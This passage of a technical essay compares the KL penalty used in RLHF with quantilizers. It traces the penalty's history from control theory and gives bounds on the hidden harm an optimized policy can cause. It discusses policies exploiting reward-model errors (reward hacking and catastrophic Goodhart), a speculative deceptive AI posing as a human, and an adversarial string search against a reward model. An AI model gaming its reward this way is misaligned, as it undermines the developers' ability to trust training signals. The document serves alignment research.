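Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, replied that with a KL penalty this can happen only if the model can't produce the posterior. Marks agreed that his model was too rigid to do so, but he didn't expect a real network to approximate such an odd distribution very well either. He also doubted that his example explained the overoptimization seen in practice, because that occurs with best-of-n too, yet best-of-n works fine in his example.

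### Conditioning as a way to build a quantilizer

Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, had made the same connection in 2022, starting from quantilizers. A quantilizer needs a trustworthy reference policy, which nobody knows how to write down. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he suggests training a generative model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. Sampling repeatedly and returning the best result then gives an approximate quantilizer.

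Jermyn doubted that this makes a model any safer at a given level of power. He argued that one sample is about as safe as a random good person, and about as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Drawing many samples and keeping the best yields more capable people, then people too capable to be likely to exist, and eventually perhaps a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Since each doubling of the samples adds only one bit of selection, he thought a larger model would probably be a better use of resources.

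A commenter replied that quantilizers were never supposed to make generative models safer, only to be safer than other kinds of systems when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. This seems right about Taylor's purpose, since she compared quantilizers with a maximizer. But Jermyn's point still holds for anyone who already has a good imitator and wants more from it, as a company does when it starts RLHF from a supervised fine-tuned model.

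Another route is to train a model, called a decision transformer, on outputs labelled with their rewards and then ask it for an output with a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as treating the model as a quantilizer. The match is exact only when luck plays no part in the reward. Suppose nine traders in ten always earn 1, and the tenth makes a bet that earns 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. The top 1% of observed profits all come from that bet, so a model conditioned on those profits will always bet and lose 8 on average. A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected profit would never bet at any q up to 0.9.

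### Whether a policy should keep its randomness

Korbak and colleagues wrote that they would not want a model to produce only the best output even if the reward were perfect. Several readers of the forum version disagreed. One argued that the best action isn't random, so a decision-maker should often converge on a single choice. If developers want ten different drafts, they should reward the model for producing them. Keeping the model near the distribution of internet text is an odd way to get them. The same reader noted that a model given several attempts at a problem can be told which ones failed, and it will then vary its answers without any randomness.

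The paper partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. It argues, however, that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. These are good practical reasons, but they justify variety as a means to better answers, which is close to the objectors' point.

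A diversity reward also relies on a proxy, and a model can satisfy it without being diverse in the way people wanted. *ProteinZero* (2025), a method for training protein-design models, uses both a KL penalty and a separate diversity reward. It includes a proof that any positive KL coefficient rules out collapse onto a single output. The diversity reward discourages designs that all point in the same direction in the model's internal representation, but it may miss a collapse onto a few designs that point in opposite directions.

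A quantilizer randomizes for a different reason. Its cap on density ratios limits the harm from anything the score omits, and also keeps it from settling on a single rare action. If the score captures everything that matters, this reason disappears, and the objectors are right that the system should just take the best action. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, meant their preference for variety to hold even with a perfect reward.

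### A second description, with one disagreement

For a known reward and a given β, the Bayesian view and the quantilization view describe the same KL-penalized policy, so measuring its outputs could not support one view over the other. The Bayesian view explains why the formula is exponential and gives a precise target to compare a trained model with. It doesn't determine how much evidence is too much, which a quantilizer's q was meant to do.

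The Bayesian and mild optimization views of the penalty can have different implications when the reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an output's effective reward in two ways, one using Bayesian inference and the other guarding against the worst plausible reward. The resulting formulas are identical except for their signs. Suppose an output's true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and β = 1. The Bayesian formula gives an effective reward of 1.43, above the average of 1, and the cautious formula gives 0.57. Most RLHF uses a single estimate of the reward, so developers don't have to choose between the formulas. But a developer who used the Bayesian formula would push the model towards the outputs whose quality is least certain, while mild optimization would call for the cautious formula.

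## The view that the penalty is an aid to training

Engineers mostly explain that they add the KL penalty because training tends to go wrong without it, and they don't mention quantilizers or Bayes' rule. One reader of the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' argument called the penalty an optimization hack, included to make sure that RLHF does well.

If the penalty is only an aid to training, its resemblance to mild optimization is a coincidence, and developers can drop it once they find a better way to keep training stable. The history partly supports this view. The penalty's mathematics comes from control theory and work on stable learning, both older than Taylor's proposal. But the researchers who brought the penalty to language models also worried about rewards they couldn't fully trust.

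### From control theory to language models

In 2007 Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of control problems in which a system already has some behaviour of its own, like a boat drifting with the current, and the controller incurs a penalty for steering it, equal to the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered behaviour. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) recast these problems as minimizing a single KL divergence, which turned the search for the best controls into statistical inference. The Bayesian reading of the penalty was therefore available in control theory 13 years before Korbak and colleagues applied it to language models. In KL control, as the field came to be known, the divergence represents the effort of steering. It doesn't imply distrust of the goal or an assumption that the unsteered behaviour is safe.

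Other researchers used the same divergence to keep learning stable. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the current policy's experience to estimate which changes would help, and the estimates get worse as the policy moves away from where it started. Relative entropy policy search, which Jan Peters and colleagues published in 2010, therefore limits the KL divergence (also called relative entropy) at each update.

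*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) justifies such limits with a theorem. The new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. Penalizing the divergence with that constant would be safe but slow, so the method limits the divergence instead, which permits larger steps. In practice it limits the average divergence over situations, which worked about as well as limiting the largest.

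*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. One version of PPO penalizes divergence from the previous policy. It halves the penalty's coefficient if an update moves the policy less than two-thirds as far as intended, and doubles it if the update moves the policy more than one and a half times as far. The other version, which did better in the paper's experiments, clips the probability ratio between the new and previous policies.

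The fixed reference policy came from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained neural networks to compose melodies and others to generate drug-like molecules. Networks trained only on existing melodies tended to produce melodies that wandered, while ordinary reinforcement learning would have overwritten what the networks had learned. The researchers therefore kept a frozen copy of each trained network and penalized divergence from it. Earlier methods had measured divergence from the policy's own previous version or from a uniform distribution over all actions. Once the reference was a model of human-made data, KL control began to resemble a quantilizer. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces the language-model penalty back through Jaques to Todorov and Kappen.

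### The reasons that researchers gave

Jaques and her colleagues wanted to preserve "information originally learned from data, as well as sample diversity". They also warned that designers often can't fully trust hand-written rewards.

That problem was more serious in their next application, chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained models on 14,232 recorded exchanges, with no new conversations during training. The models were rewarded for asking questions and for signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as cheerful replies and how often they typed "ha". Without the penalty, a model learned to ask a question in every turn and to write the maximum 30 tokens, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?". Ninety paid raters then talked to the bots and scored them on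 five qualities, for a possible total of 35 points. Models with the penalty averaged 14.0 to 14.7, and those without it averaged 10.6 to 11.9.

In this experiment the penalty could not have helped by encouraging the model to try new things, because the model had no way to do so. The problem was that a model with little data on some sentences will overrate some of them by chance, and maximizing picks out the overrated ones. This is Goodhart's law again, with errors in the model's estimates of future reward as well as in the reward itself. The penalty prevented much of the damage, but it could not correct the flaws in the reward. The trained bots got more positive reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no better.

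Ziegler and colleagues cited both of these papers when they applied the penalty to GPT-2 later in 2019. They used it for three purposes. It acted as an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. It kept the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", r being the learned reward. It was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style of a passage and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

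Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons, writing that the penalty encourages the policy to explore and that it prevents outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". The 2022 InstructGPT paper gave only one reason, to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

| Work | Fluent or realistic outputs | Exploration or variety | Stable learning | Limits of the reward |
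|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, music and molecules | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |

Only the last column has a "yes" in every row. Later writers nevertheless often list stability first. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that the penalty stabilizes training and stops the policy from overfitting the reward. It cites Ouyang and Stiennon, but neither mentions stability when introducing the penalty. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, discusses the exploitation of reward model errors under the heading of training stability. If "training stability" is used this broadly, almost any safety measure that acts during training would count as a training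 aid.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, separates the penalty's statistical role from its algorithmic one. Statistically, the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model was trained. Algorithmically, it subtracts from the policy's reward whenever the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

### Fluent text can still be harmful

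Fluency is the easiest of these purposes to mistake for safety. Ziegler and colleagues saw the difference when a change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while it was trained to produce text that labelers would rate as low as possible. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

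The penalty worked as a training aid, in that the text was fluent and learning went smoothly. A quantilizer might not have helped much either. The published sentiment runs had a target divergence of 10 nats, and a quantilizer with that divergence has a q of about one in 22,000, which would still allow text that the reference policy almost never produces. A limit tight enough to keep text readable can be far too loose to protect against a badly wrong reward.

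### Two meanings of exploration

Exploration in reinforcement learning means trying a range of outputs, so that training can discover which ones score well. The penalty has a mixed effect on it, which is easier to see after splitting the formula in two:

−β · KL(P, Q) = β · H(P) + β · E[ ln Q ]

Here H(P) is the entropy of the new policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The first term rewards variety of any kind, and the second rewards outputs to which the reference policy gives high probability.

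Suppose the three-answer example from earlier sections had a fourth answer, a string of gibberish that the reference policy gives one time in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores 3, the same as answer C. With only an entropy bonus at β = 1, the trained policy gives the gibberish 46% of the time, as often as C. With the full KL penalty, the policy gives it about six times in a million. This is why Ziegler and colleagues got only more varied gibberish when they tried an entropy bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports that a model can collect a larger entropy bonus just by writing longer responses, so the experimenters had to adjust the bonus for length.

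The variety that the first term preserves is useful in training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs for reasoning, entropy fell sharply at the start and stayed low without a KL penalty or another remedy. A KL coefficient of only 0.0001 helped prevent this. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on models that write database queries, reports a similar collapse within about 40 steps, after which accuracy stopped improving.

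But the second term discourages any answer that the reference policy rarely gives, even if it is a discovery. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, reports that training was expected to move the model far from its starting point and that a KL penalty mostly hindered this. Loosening PPO-style clipping to allow larger increases in a token's probability preserved variety. The paper also reports that, with an entropy bonus, the same coefficient let entropy fall on mathematics problems but made it explode on a mixture of mathematics and code.

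*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes a compromise that weights the penalty at each token by how certain the pretrained model was, so the new policy can deviate more where that model was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. Exploration is therefore a reason to use a KL penalty, but developers who care only about exploration have several substitutes.

### A fixed reference and a limit on each update

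The PPO penalty of 2017 and the RLHF penalty of 2019 both use the KL divergence, but with its arguments in opposite orders. PPO compares the policy with a recent version of itself, while RLHF compares it with a fixed model.

To see how much this matters, suppose that training finds the best policy for a given β, makes that policy the new reference, and starts again. The first round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. So does every later round. After k rounds the result is

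P(y) = Q(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ) / Z

where Q is still the original reference policy. This is the same policy that a single round would produce with a coefficient of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 allow as much change as one round at β = 0.1.

In the three-answer example at β = 1, answer C has a probability of 59% after one round, 93% after two and 99% after three. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 59% however long training continued. A penalty on each update only slows convergence to the highest-scoring output.

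*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a moving reference on summarization and notes that measuring divergence from the latest policy instead of the first effectively weakens the penalty. The proposed method combines the moving reference with a reward model retrained as the policy changes. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Adjusting β improved ordinary PPO's gold score, but the score stayed below that of the method with the retrained reward model. Each of these smaller comparisons used a single random seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result suggests that keeping the reward accurate can achieve more than finding the best penalty for an inaccurate one.

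### A controller for the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues had a practical problem with β. Runs that used the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β to reach it:

error = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

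The program first measures how far the policy currently is from the reference policy. It expresses the gap from the target as a fraction of the target, and cuts off anything beyond 20% in either direction. Then it changes β by a tenth of that fraction. For the sentiment task, with a target of 10 nats, the adjustments look like this:

| Measured KL (nats) | Gap from target | After clipping | Change in β |
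|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −80% | −20% | −2% |
| 9.5 | −5% | −5% | −0.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 11 | +10% | +10% | +1% |
| 15 | +50% | +20% | +2% |

Early in training the policy has barely moved, so β falls and the reward has more influence. When the policy overshoots, β rises and pulls it back. No single adjustment exceeds 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments, whereas the PPO version could double it after one update. The sentiment runs had about 1,950 batches, which left plenty of time for β to reach the right level.

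The controller makes the penalty much more like a quantilizer, because the developer chooses the amount of optimization in advance, as with q. When β is constant, a large reward can outweigh the penalty for a large divergence, as in the market-crash example. If someone multiplied every reward by ten with the controller in place, β would rise about tenfold and the policy would end up roughly the same.

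The target differs in that it doesn't cap the density ratio of any single output and applies to the divergence averaged over prompts. A policy could meet a 10-nat target by diverging 40 nats on one prompt in ten and about 6.7 nats on the others.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that developers have since mostly returned to a small constant β or removed the penalty. They still monitor the KL divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

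### Christiano and Hilton on what the penalty is for

Two people who had worked on RLHF commented on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' argument. One of them, the reader who objected that the best action isn't random, was apparently Paul Christiano, since a later commenter calls him Paul. Christiano also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues and the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues. He valued the penalty mostly because it keeps the policy exploring and makes it change "slowly enough for the reward model to keep up". More speculatively, he thought the same might apply to a human overseer whose judgement becomes unreliable when a model changes too fast.

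The other was the commenter whom Christiano's comment names as Jacob Hilton. He thought that a well-tuned PPO might not need the KL term, as long as training changes the policy only a little, because PPO has an implicit "local" KL penalty of its own.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that PPO's clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies. The strength of this penalty varies from sample to sample, and it switches on at the edge of the permitted range. On five simulated robot-control tasks, the clipping and KL-penalty versions had indistinguishable training curves.

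The proof doesn't make the KL term redundant, because it concerns only successive policies. Hilton's claim depends on his condition that training stops before the policy has moved far. The limited number of updates then keeps the policy near its starting point, as a penalty toward a fixed reference would. He said that with much more optimization, he would expect a trade-off between exploring and exploiting what the policy has already learned.

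Christiano's reason permits less optimization than it seems to, because the reward model can keep up with the policy only if someone retrains it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments, collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. On summarization, labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained with a frozen reward model about two-thirds of the time. Retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from the supervised model, so the reward model was much less able to keep up with the policy.

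Another commenter disagreed with Christiano about the long run. Christiano seemed to expect that people would eventually be able to give good feedback even on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. The commenter argued that someone who doubts this has a strong reason to stay close to existing data, because the feedback will remain exploitable.

### Where the explanation overlaps with mild optimization

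If the penalty is an aid to training, it should be removable once learning is over. *ReToolSQL* removes it in stages, lowering the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80. The early penalty preserved exploration long enough for accuracy to keep improving. Removing it makes sense when a computer can run the query and check the result. If the reward came from a model of human preferences, the policy could freely exploit that model's remaining errors in the last stage of training.

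When the KL penalty is meant to aid exploration or keep updates stable, the "aid to training" view is a rival to mild optimization. Both purposes concern how training reaches a good policy, other methods can serve them, and neither is a reason to restrain the finished policy.

Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, by contrast, limits how hard training optimizes a score because optimizing it further would probably do harm. This is half of what Taylor and her colleagues meant by mild optimization, even if it is called a training aid. The other half is restraint in pursuing even a correct goal, and none of the five papers in the table gives that as a reason for the penalty. If Christiano's reward model did keep up perfectly, his reasons would not limit how far the policy could move from the original, while a quantilizer would still limit how hard it optimizes.

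The two approaches also require different things of the reference policy. A reward model is reliable near the outputs that labelers have compared, whether or not those outputs are good. If the reference policy often gave dangerous advice, labelers would see many examples of it, and the reward model might then judge such advice very accurately. Taylor's argument instead requires that the reference policy seldom do anything terrible, but allows the score to be badly wrong about any action.

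## The view that the penalty lacks what makes a quantilizer safe

Taylor's case for quantilizers includes a guarantee about harm that the proxy reward doesn't measure. If people know only that the reference policy causes little of this harm on average, then no policy offers more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case harm. The LessWrong commenter who thought the resemblance to RLHF was beside the point was writing under a simple introduction to quantilizers. They agreed that RLHF also keeps a policy close to a safer one, but they valued quantilizers for the proof of this guarantee.

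A KL penalty has guarantees too, but they require stronger assumptions, and they are weakest for disasters that are rare and very costly.

### The cost bound and why nothing beats it

Let c(y) be any harm from output y that the proxy reward leaves out. One natural definition is how much worse y is than doing nothing, or zero if y is better. Nobody has to know c, but it cannot be negative.

A quantilizer gives no output more than 1/q times its reference probability. Its expected cost is therefore

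Σ P(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ ( Q(y)/q ) · c(y) = (1/q) · (expected cost of the reference policy)

where P is the quantilizer and Q is the reference policy. As MIRI put it when announcing the result, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much on average as relying on the reference policy, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer costs at most 100 times as much.

No policy with a larger density ratio can offer the same guarantee. Suppose a policy makes one output 50 times as likely as the reference policy does. If that output has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, the policy's expected cost is 50 times the reference policy's. So when the cost is unknown, the strongest guarantee is that a policy's expected cost is at most its largest density ratio times the reference policy's. A quantilizer picks at random for the same reason. If people take an action one time in a thousand, a policy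 that always takes it has a density ratio of 1,000, however ordinary the action looks.

The theorem also shows that no policy with the same guarantee about expected harm earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as a cap of 1/q allows.

A developer can use the two halves together to choose q. In the earlier example, where rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, suppose the reference policy has an expected hidden cost of 0.005 in the same units. A quantilizer averages a reward of 1 − q/2 and has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.005/q. The gap between the average reward and this upper bound is largest at q = 0.1, which guarantees the developer an expected reward, minus hidden cost, of at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the reference policy's expected hidden cost were 0.5 or more, the best q would be 1,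 which means simply imitating the reference policy.

A KL solution tuned for the same purpose does best at a β of about 0.07, where it guarantees 0.86. That is a small loss only because evenly spread rewards keep the KL solution's density ratios low.

### How far a rare output can rise

Suppose a developer limits the divergence to 0.1 nats, which sounds strict. A quantilizer with that divergence has a q of about 0.905, so it can't make anything more than 1.11 times as likely. Under the KL limit, an output that the reference policy gives one time in a million can rise to about 1.2%, an increase of nearly 12,000 times:

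0.0119 · ln( 0.0119 / 0.000001 ) + 0.9881 · ln( 0.9881 / 0.999999 ) ≈ 0.112 − 0.012 = 0.100

The KL divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The logarithm of 12,000 is only 9.4, and it has a weight of only 1.2% in the average. If the rare output scores higher than all the others, and the others all score the same, this policy also earns the most reward possible within the limit.

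| KL divergence (nats) | Highest chance of the one-in-a-million output under a KL limit | Increase | Largest increase under a quantilizer with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,570 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11,900 times | 1.11 times |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 76% | 763,000 times | 22,000 times |

If the rare output is a market crash that does a trillion dollars of damage, the reference policy's expected cost is $1 million per decision. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1.11 million, while the KL limit allows an expected cost of about $11.9 billion.

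If the crash were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more damaging, the reference policy's expected cost would still be $1 million, and the quantilizer's bound would still be $1.11 million. But the KL limit would let the new policy cause the crash about 0.7% of the time, at an expected cost of about $6.8 trillion. Repeating the change makes this expected cost grow without bound. So under any KL limit above zero, a low expected cost for the reference policy does not bound the new policy's expected cost.

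### What a KL limit does guarantee

A KL limit does bound the expected cost if people know more about how the cost is distributed. The relevant inequality carries the names of the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any positive number t,

E_P[c] ≤ ( KL(P, Q) + ln E_Q[ exp(t·c) ] ) / t

where E_P averages over the new policy's outputs and E_Q over the reference policy's. It follows from the algebra behind the Bayesian view. No policy can score higher on E[r] − β · KL than β · ln Z, and Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Imagine a saboteur who trains the policy to cause as much hidden cost as possible under a KL penalty. Putting c in place of r and 1/t in place of β, then rearranging, gives the inequality.

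The bound is useful only if the average of exp(t·c) is finite for some positive t. This requires the cost to be light-tailed, meaning that very large costs are exponentially rare. If the cost has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, for example, a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can't raise the average above 1.52. If the cost is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(t·c) is infinite for every positive t, and the inequality puts no limit on the policy's average cost. Taylor's bound requires only the average cost under the reference.

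For light-tailed costs, the KL bound can be the tighter of the two. For exponentially distributed costs and a divergence of ln 10 nats, the KL bound is 4.89, whereas Taylor's theorem gives 10 for the quantilizer with that divergence. This doesn't put the quantilizer at a disadvantage, because its divergence never exceeds ln(1/q) and both bounds therefore apply to it.

The commenter who stressed Taylor's theorem also pointed out that ideal training under a KL constraint is optimal by similar criteria. To derive one, suppose the hidden harm c, which may now be negative (a benefit), satisfies E_Q[exp(c/β)] ≤ K for some constant K. The largest possible expected harm is then β · KL(P, Q) + β · ln K. Maximizing the proxy reward minus this amount is equivalent to maximizing the RLHF objective, since the two differ only by a constant.

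So the penalty also protects against a worst case, but only among hidden costs that satisfy a demanding condition. At β = 0.05, an output with a hidden cost of 1 counts as e^20, or about 485 million, in the average that K limits. To meet the condition with K = 2, the reference policy could produce such outputs at most about four times in a billion. A smaller β requires serious harm to be even rarer under the reference policy.

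These results describe ideal policies. The same commenter noted that algorithms such as PPO seem to have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and divergence, so policies trained with them don't satisfy the criterion exactly.

### A partial rescue from bounded rewards

The one-in-a-million example considered every policy within a KL limit. RLHF aims at one particular policy, the exponential one, and this has a cap on its density ratios if the proxy reward has a limited range. Each density ratio is exp(r/β)/Z. Because Z is an average of exp(r/β), it can't be smaller than the lowest value being averaged. If the rewards span a range R, it follows that

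density ratio ≤ exp(R/β)

Taylor's argument then applies with exp(R/β) in place of 1/q. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the expected hidden cost is at most about 485 million times the reference policy's. This guarantee holds, but it is too loose for almost anyone to use. Carey made the same complaint about prompted language models, whose q is so low that any quantilizer guarantee is very weak.

The bound is often far above the actual maximum density ratio. With evenly spread rewards, that maximum is only about 20 at β = 0.05. It approaches the bound of 485 million only when almost every reference output scores near the bottom and a very rare one scores near the top.

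A developer can get a tighter bound on the density ratio by sampling from the reference policy. If a fraction f of its outputs score within g of the highest possible reward, then Z is at least f · exp((highest reward − g)/β), and no density ratio can exceed exp(g/β)/f. For example, if 1% of the outputs score within 0.05 of the top and β = 0.05, the bound is e/0.01, or about 272. With a pass-or-fail reward, g is zero and the bound is 1/f.

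The dangerous case is therefore a score that almost no reference output reaches. An exploitable flaw in a reward model creates this case, because the model then scores a kind of text that people never write above any good answer. The first policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a penalty produced such text.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Learned reward models usually have no built-in maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy reward as true quality plus error. They found that whether a KL penalty can still protect true quality without a maximum depends on the tails of the error.

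Their first theorem shows that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an average reward as high as anyone likes and a divergence as small as anyone likes. The proof moves a small amount of probability onto extreme scores. Raising the chance of scoring above a high threshold t to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The divergence depends on how quickly high scores become rare.

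| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | KL if the original chance is 1/t³ | KL if the original chance is e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed column, the divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In the light-tailed column, more extreme scores bring no saving.

A second theorem shows that as the divergence shrinks to zero, the average of a light-tailed quantity returns to its value under the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed and error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the two theorems together imply that some policies have almost no divergence and an enormous proxy reward, but true quality no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen however error and quality are related. In this case the exponential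 formula also fails, because Z is infinite for every β and the RLHF objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought that reward and divergence were more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty. They were more worried about a fixed KL target, like the one Ziegler's controller maintained. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. With the divergence fixed, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by lowering quality or exploiting less often. Once the reward is large, lowering quality loses less reward than exploiting less often, so quality falls. The controller makes the amount of optimization predictable, as q does, but it doesn't stop that optimization from going into a few absurd outputs.

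Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed comparing the situations two policies reach instead of the actions they take, but the theorem also applies to a KL penalty on situations.

### The independence assumption

However, the paper also shows that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This follows from the exponential formula, because exp((V + X)/β), where V is quality and X is error, equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, multiplying by the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, so the new policy's quality is the same as it would be with a perfect reward at the same β. The only harm the errors do is to increase the divergence.

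This does not hold for real reward models, because it would rule out overoptimization, and Stiennon and colleagues had already found that labelers came to dislike heavily optimized summaries. Kwa and colleagues favored the explanation that error and quality are not independent in practice, since text with a high error may have features that people dislike. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, even though the public ones they tested did not.

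It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Errors occur only for outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the extreme rewards then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, because an excellent output has no error to raise its reward above its quality. However high a reward the developer demands, quality can't get much above 1.

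### Measuring the tails of two reward models

To see which theorem applied, Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as did Starling's scores on the texts from Llama. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The Llama result matters most because a chatbot is a far more realistic reference policy than a generator of random strings.

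Sampling reveals little about extremes, so the researchers also used a method from jailbreak research to search for strings that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would almost never have written it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Selecting Llama's better answers would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

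This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. A flaw that appears in one text in a million would have had less than a 2% chance of turning up among 16,000 samples, and the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings. The experiments also measured rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Light tails are enough for the good theorem only if errors are also independent of quality, an assumption the researchers doubted.

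A developer can remove the heavy tail by bounding the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping creates a new error for some tasks, such as trading, where profits really are heavy-tailed and a clipped reward penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### Why a hard threshold fails in the same theorem

One result in the paper seems to count against quantilizers, which accept only outputs whose reward is above some threshold instead of penalizing divergence. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted outputs falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. (Quality must also have a finite average, and the theorem's condition on the error is slightly stricter than heavy tails.)

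The result is nevertheless consistent with Taylor's bound. Raising the threshold without limit makes q approach zero, so 1/q grows without limit and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Taylor proposed fixing q in advance. The bound also limits only the harm that optimization adds. In the theorem, the policy's quality falls back to the reference policy's average, so optimization has brought no benefit but has not made the policy worse.

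Suppose the true quality of outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward equals quality except in one output in 1,000, where a flaw produces a huge reward regardless of quality.

| q | Share of flawed outputs chosen | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.03 | 3.3% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.50 |

If q is too small, quantilizing loses all its benefit, as the theorem would suggest. But at q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses a flawed output only 1% of the time, whether the flaw earns a reward of 10 or 10 billion. Under a KL limit with the same divergence, the best policy depends on the size of the false reward. As that reward grows, the policy's share of flawed outputs rises to about 43%, and its average quality falls to 0.50. For this kind of error, the quantilizer does better because it caps density ratios, and the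 developer doesn't have to know how bad the flaw is.

### A penalty between KL and a cap

Developers who want something closer to a quantilizer can keep a smooth penalty and change the divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization and proposes adding the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence grows with the average density ratio, while KL uses the average of the ratio's logarithm. It is equivalent to the Rényi divergence of order 2, which lies between KL and the quantilizer's cap.

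For evenly spread rewards, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty falls between the quantilizer and the KL solution when all three have the same KL divergence of ln 10 nats.

| Policy | Average reward | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio | Chance of scoring above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Chi-squared solution | 0.960 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 15.8% |
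| KL solution | 0.963 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 23.8% |

They differ much more on rare outputs. Under a limit of 0.1 on the order-2 divergence, the one-in-a-million crash can become about 325 times as likely. Its expected cost would then be $325 million, compared with $1.11 million for the quantilizer and as much as $11.9 billion under a KL limit.

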